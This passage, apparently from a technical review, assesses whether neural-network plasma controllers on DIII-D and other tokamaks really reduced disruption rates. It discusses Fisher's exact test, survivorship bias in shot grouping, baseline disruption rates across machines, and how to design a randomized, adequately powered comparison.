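Fisher's exact test is the standard way to compare two groups this small. It keeps the total number of disruptions fixed and calculates how often a random division of the shots would produce a difference at least as unlikely as the observed one. The test requires the size of each group, which Seo and colleagues do not give in their text, so the table gives results for several possible sizes.

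| Disrupted before learned control | Disrupted under learned control | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 11 | 2 of 6 | 0.028 |
| 10 of 11 | 2 of 4 | 0.15 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 of 6 | 0.24 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.52 |

The first row assumes that all 17 shot numbers from 193266 to 193282 produced a plasma and belonged to the comparison. Only that row has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Its p-value would be even lower if the session began earlier and the additional shots also disrupted.

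The way the team grouped the shots is a bigger problem than the small size of the groups. The "before" group includes shots in which the plasma tore before a planned handover to learned control. A fair comparison would put these with the other shots planned for learned control. In the most favorable case, moving one of them raises the p-value from 0.028 to 0.10, and moving three raises it to 0.29.

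This grouping can make a useless controller look effective. Suppose half of the surviving plasmas tear in each second of a three-second flat top, whatever the controller does. A team runs 16 shots without the controller and plans to hand over to it after one second in another 16.

Without the controller, 14 of the 16 plasmas tear. In the controller group, eight tear before the handover and six of the remaining eight tear afterward, which is also 14 of 16. If the team counts the eight early failures as shots without the controller, the failure rate is 22 in 24 (92%) without it and six in eight (75%) with it, so the controller appears to help even though it has no effect.

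How strongly this affected the real session depends partly on whether a plasma that has survived for a while is safer than a new one. Bardoczi and colleagues think it isn't. They argue that more tearing modes appear early in the flat top only because more plasmas are still intact then. If they are right, a plasma that reaches handover faces the same risk per second as before, with fewer seconds left.

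Turco, Luce and colleagues (2020) reach a different conclusion in *Scenario optimization and instability monitoring to reach the Q=10 ITER mission*, based on about 240 DIII-D plasmas in the same scenario. They found that 67% of the instabilities appeared in the first 1.3 seconds at full pressure, and they expect plasmas that get past this stage to have a high chance of remaining stable. If they are right, the plasmas that reached handover were already less likely to become unstable, which would make the bias worse.

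A constant rate can also produce many early failures, so the 67% does not show whether the rate changes over time. Bardoczi and colleagues' method suits this question better because it divides the failures in each period by the number of plasmas still at risk. However, few plasmas remain late in the flat top, so their late rates are less certain. The comparison is biased whether or not the rate is constant.

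A separate problem is that all the conventional shots came first, so any improvement in the machine or in the operators' understanding of it during the day would favor the network. This is a realistic concern in the ITER baseline scenario. Turco and colleagues made these plasmas much more stable by delaying the heating or raising the current more slowly, and they eliminated late tearing modes by adding a small flow of gas. Similar adjustments during a session could prevent disruptions without a network.

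Fisher's test cannot correct for any of this, because its p-value accounts only for chance differences under random assignment, and these shots weren't assigned at random. The session is a promising first result, but it doesn't establish that the network reduced the disruption rate.

### Ordinary disruption rates

Another option is to compare the learned-control shots with each machine's usual disruption rate. The best overall estimate is for DIII-D, where Sweeney and colleagues found 5,783 disruptions in about 22,500 shots, or 26%, with a 95% interval of only 25.1% to 26.3%. In a sample of 100 of these disruptions, 85 occurred during the flat top and 15 during the ramp-down. The true total is higher because the study's definition misses some slower ramp-down disruptions.

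That average covers types of plasma with very different disruption rates. Turco and colleagues looked at 163 randomly chosen DIII-D shots from seven years of "advanced tokamak" experiments, which use a high safety factor, and found no disruptions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2% on the rate for such plasmas. For the ITER baseline scenario, they write only that a tearing mode ended "many" shots, usually causing a disruption within 50 to 150 milliseconds of locking in place.

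Bardoczi and colleagues also examined a much wider set of 7,711 H-mode shots with a low safety factor. Of these, 697 (9%) developed the type of tearing mode that most often leads to disruptions. That figure is a rate of tearing modes, not disruptions, and many of the plasmas were less demanding than those in the learned-control session.

For TCV, the VAE study (named for the type of neural network it used) includes 1,147 disruptions in 1,629 shots, or 70%. This can't be taken as TCV's normal rate because the researchers selected shots that either disrupted in the flat top or ended normally, and they warn that the set is biased toward disruptions.

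KSTAR's disruption rate is harder to summarize. Zamkovska (2024) analyzed four full years of KSTAR operation, along with data from two other machines, and found that disruptions depended partly on the details of how each machine ended its shots. The main causes also changed from year to year, and upgrades reduced the rate. *High-Accuracy Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting for database analysis and real-time application* reports a separate test of disruption forecasting on KSTAR, in which about half of more than 50 plasmas disrupted. The team chose plasmas at risk from a particular kind of instability, so the 50% reflects that selection.

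On JET, the rate also depended on the type of plasma. It reached 80% in the baseline scenario planned for ITER but was about 20% in an alternative called the hybrid scenario. A learned controller could therefore do better or worse than the machine's average just because of the scenario it was tested in.

A shorter control window also leaves less time for a disruption to occur. The TCV data set averages 0.65 disruptions per second over 1,769 seconds of flat top. Even at that inflated rate, only 12% of ordinary plasmas would disrupt within 200 milliseconds, the length of the droplet shot's window, compared with 48% within a full second.

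Most learned controllers also take over after the riskiest part of the start-up. On DIII-D, excluding shots that disrupted in the first second lowers the overall disruption rate from 26% to 23%, even without learned control.

Studies also define disruptions differently. Sweeney and colleagues identified them by how quickly the current fell. *Enhancing Disruption Prediction through Bayesian Neural Network in KSTAR* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which studied 301 shots, marked the final loss of current at the point where it dropped below 200 kA. The choice of rule can change both how many disruptions are counted and whether one falls inside the control window.

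### How to run a fair test

A fair test would compare the learned controller with the best available conventional one, on the same type of plasma and during the same sessions. The PCS could choose between them at random at handover. Every plasma in both groups would then have survived until handover, which would remove the bias in the DIII-D comparison. Operators also couldn't prepare the plasma differently for one controller, because they wouldn't know which one the PCS would choose.

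To limit the effect of changes during the day, the team could run the shots in pairs, one under each controller in random order. Simple alternation would also spread slow changes across both groups, but operators could predict the next controller. Random order also provides a sound basis for the statistics. Six pairs have 64 possible orders, so if the conventional shot disrupted and the learned one survived in all six, the two-sided p-value would be 2/64, or 0.03. With five such pairs, it would be 0.06.

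The team would need to freeze both controllers and write down several rules before the first shot:

- How many shots it will run, and what it will do if a plasma never reaches handover.
- What counts as a disruption, and whether the count continues after a planned return to conventional control.
- How it will classify interlock trips and hardware faults.

If a fallback controller replaces the network and saves the plasma, the shot should still count in the learned group, with the intervention recorded. Excluding such shots would remove the hardest control situations from the network's record.

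Smaller improvements take more shots to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the disruption rate from 91% to 33%, roughly the difference in the most favorable reading of the DIII-D session, a team would need about 14 shots in each group. A drop from 50% to 20% would take about 45 in each group, and a drop from 25% to 12.5% about 170. These figures assume independent shots and the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

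Recording how badly each shot ended can reduce the number of shots needed, because a final current or energy contains more information than a yes-or-no outcome. This is why the TCV ramp-down team could find a statistically significant difference with only 12 shots.

Testing at the end of other scientists' experiments is also practical. Mehta and colleagues already had a comparison group from the same experiments, so they could have run a controlled trial in about the same machine time by choosing the ramp-down at random in each shot. The 2022 TCV work used about 100 shots, which would have been enough to detect a drop in a rate from 50% to 20%.
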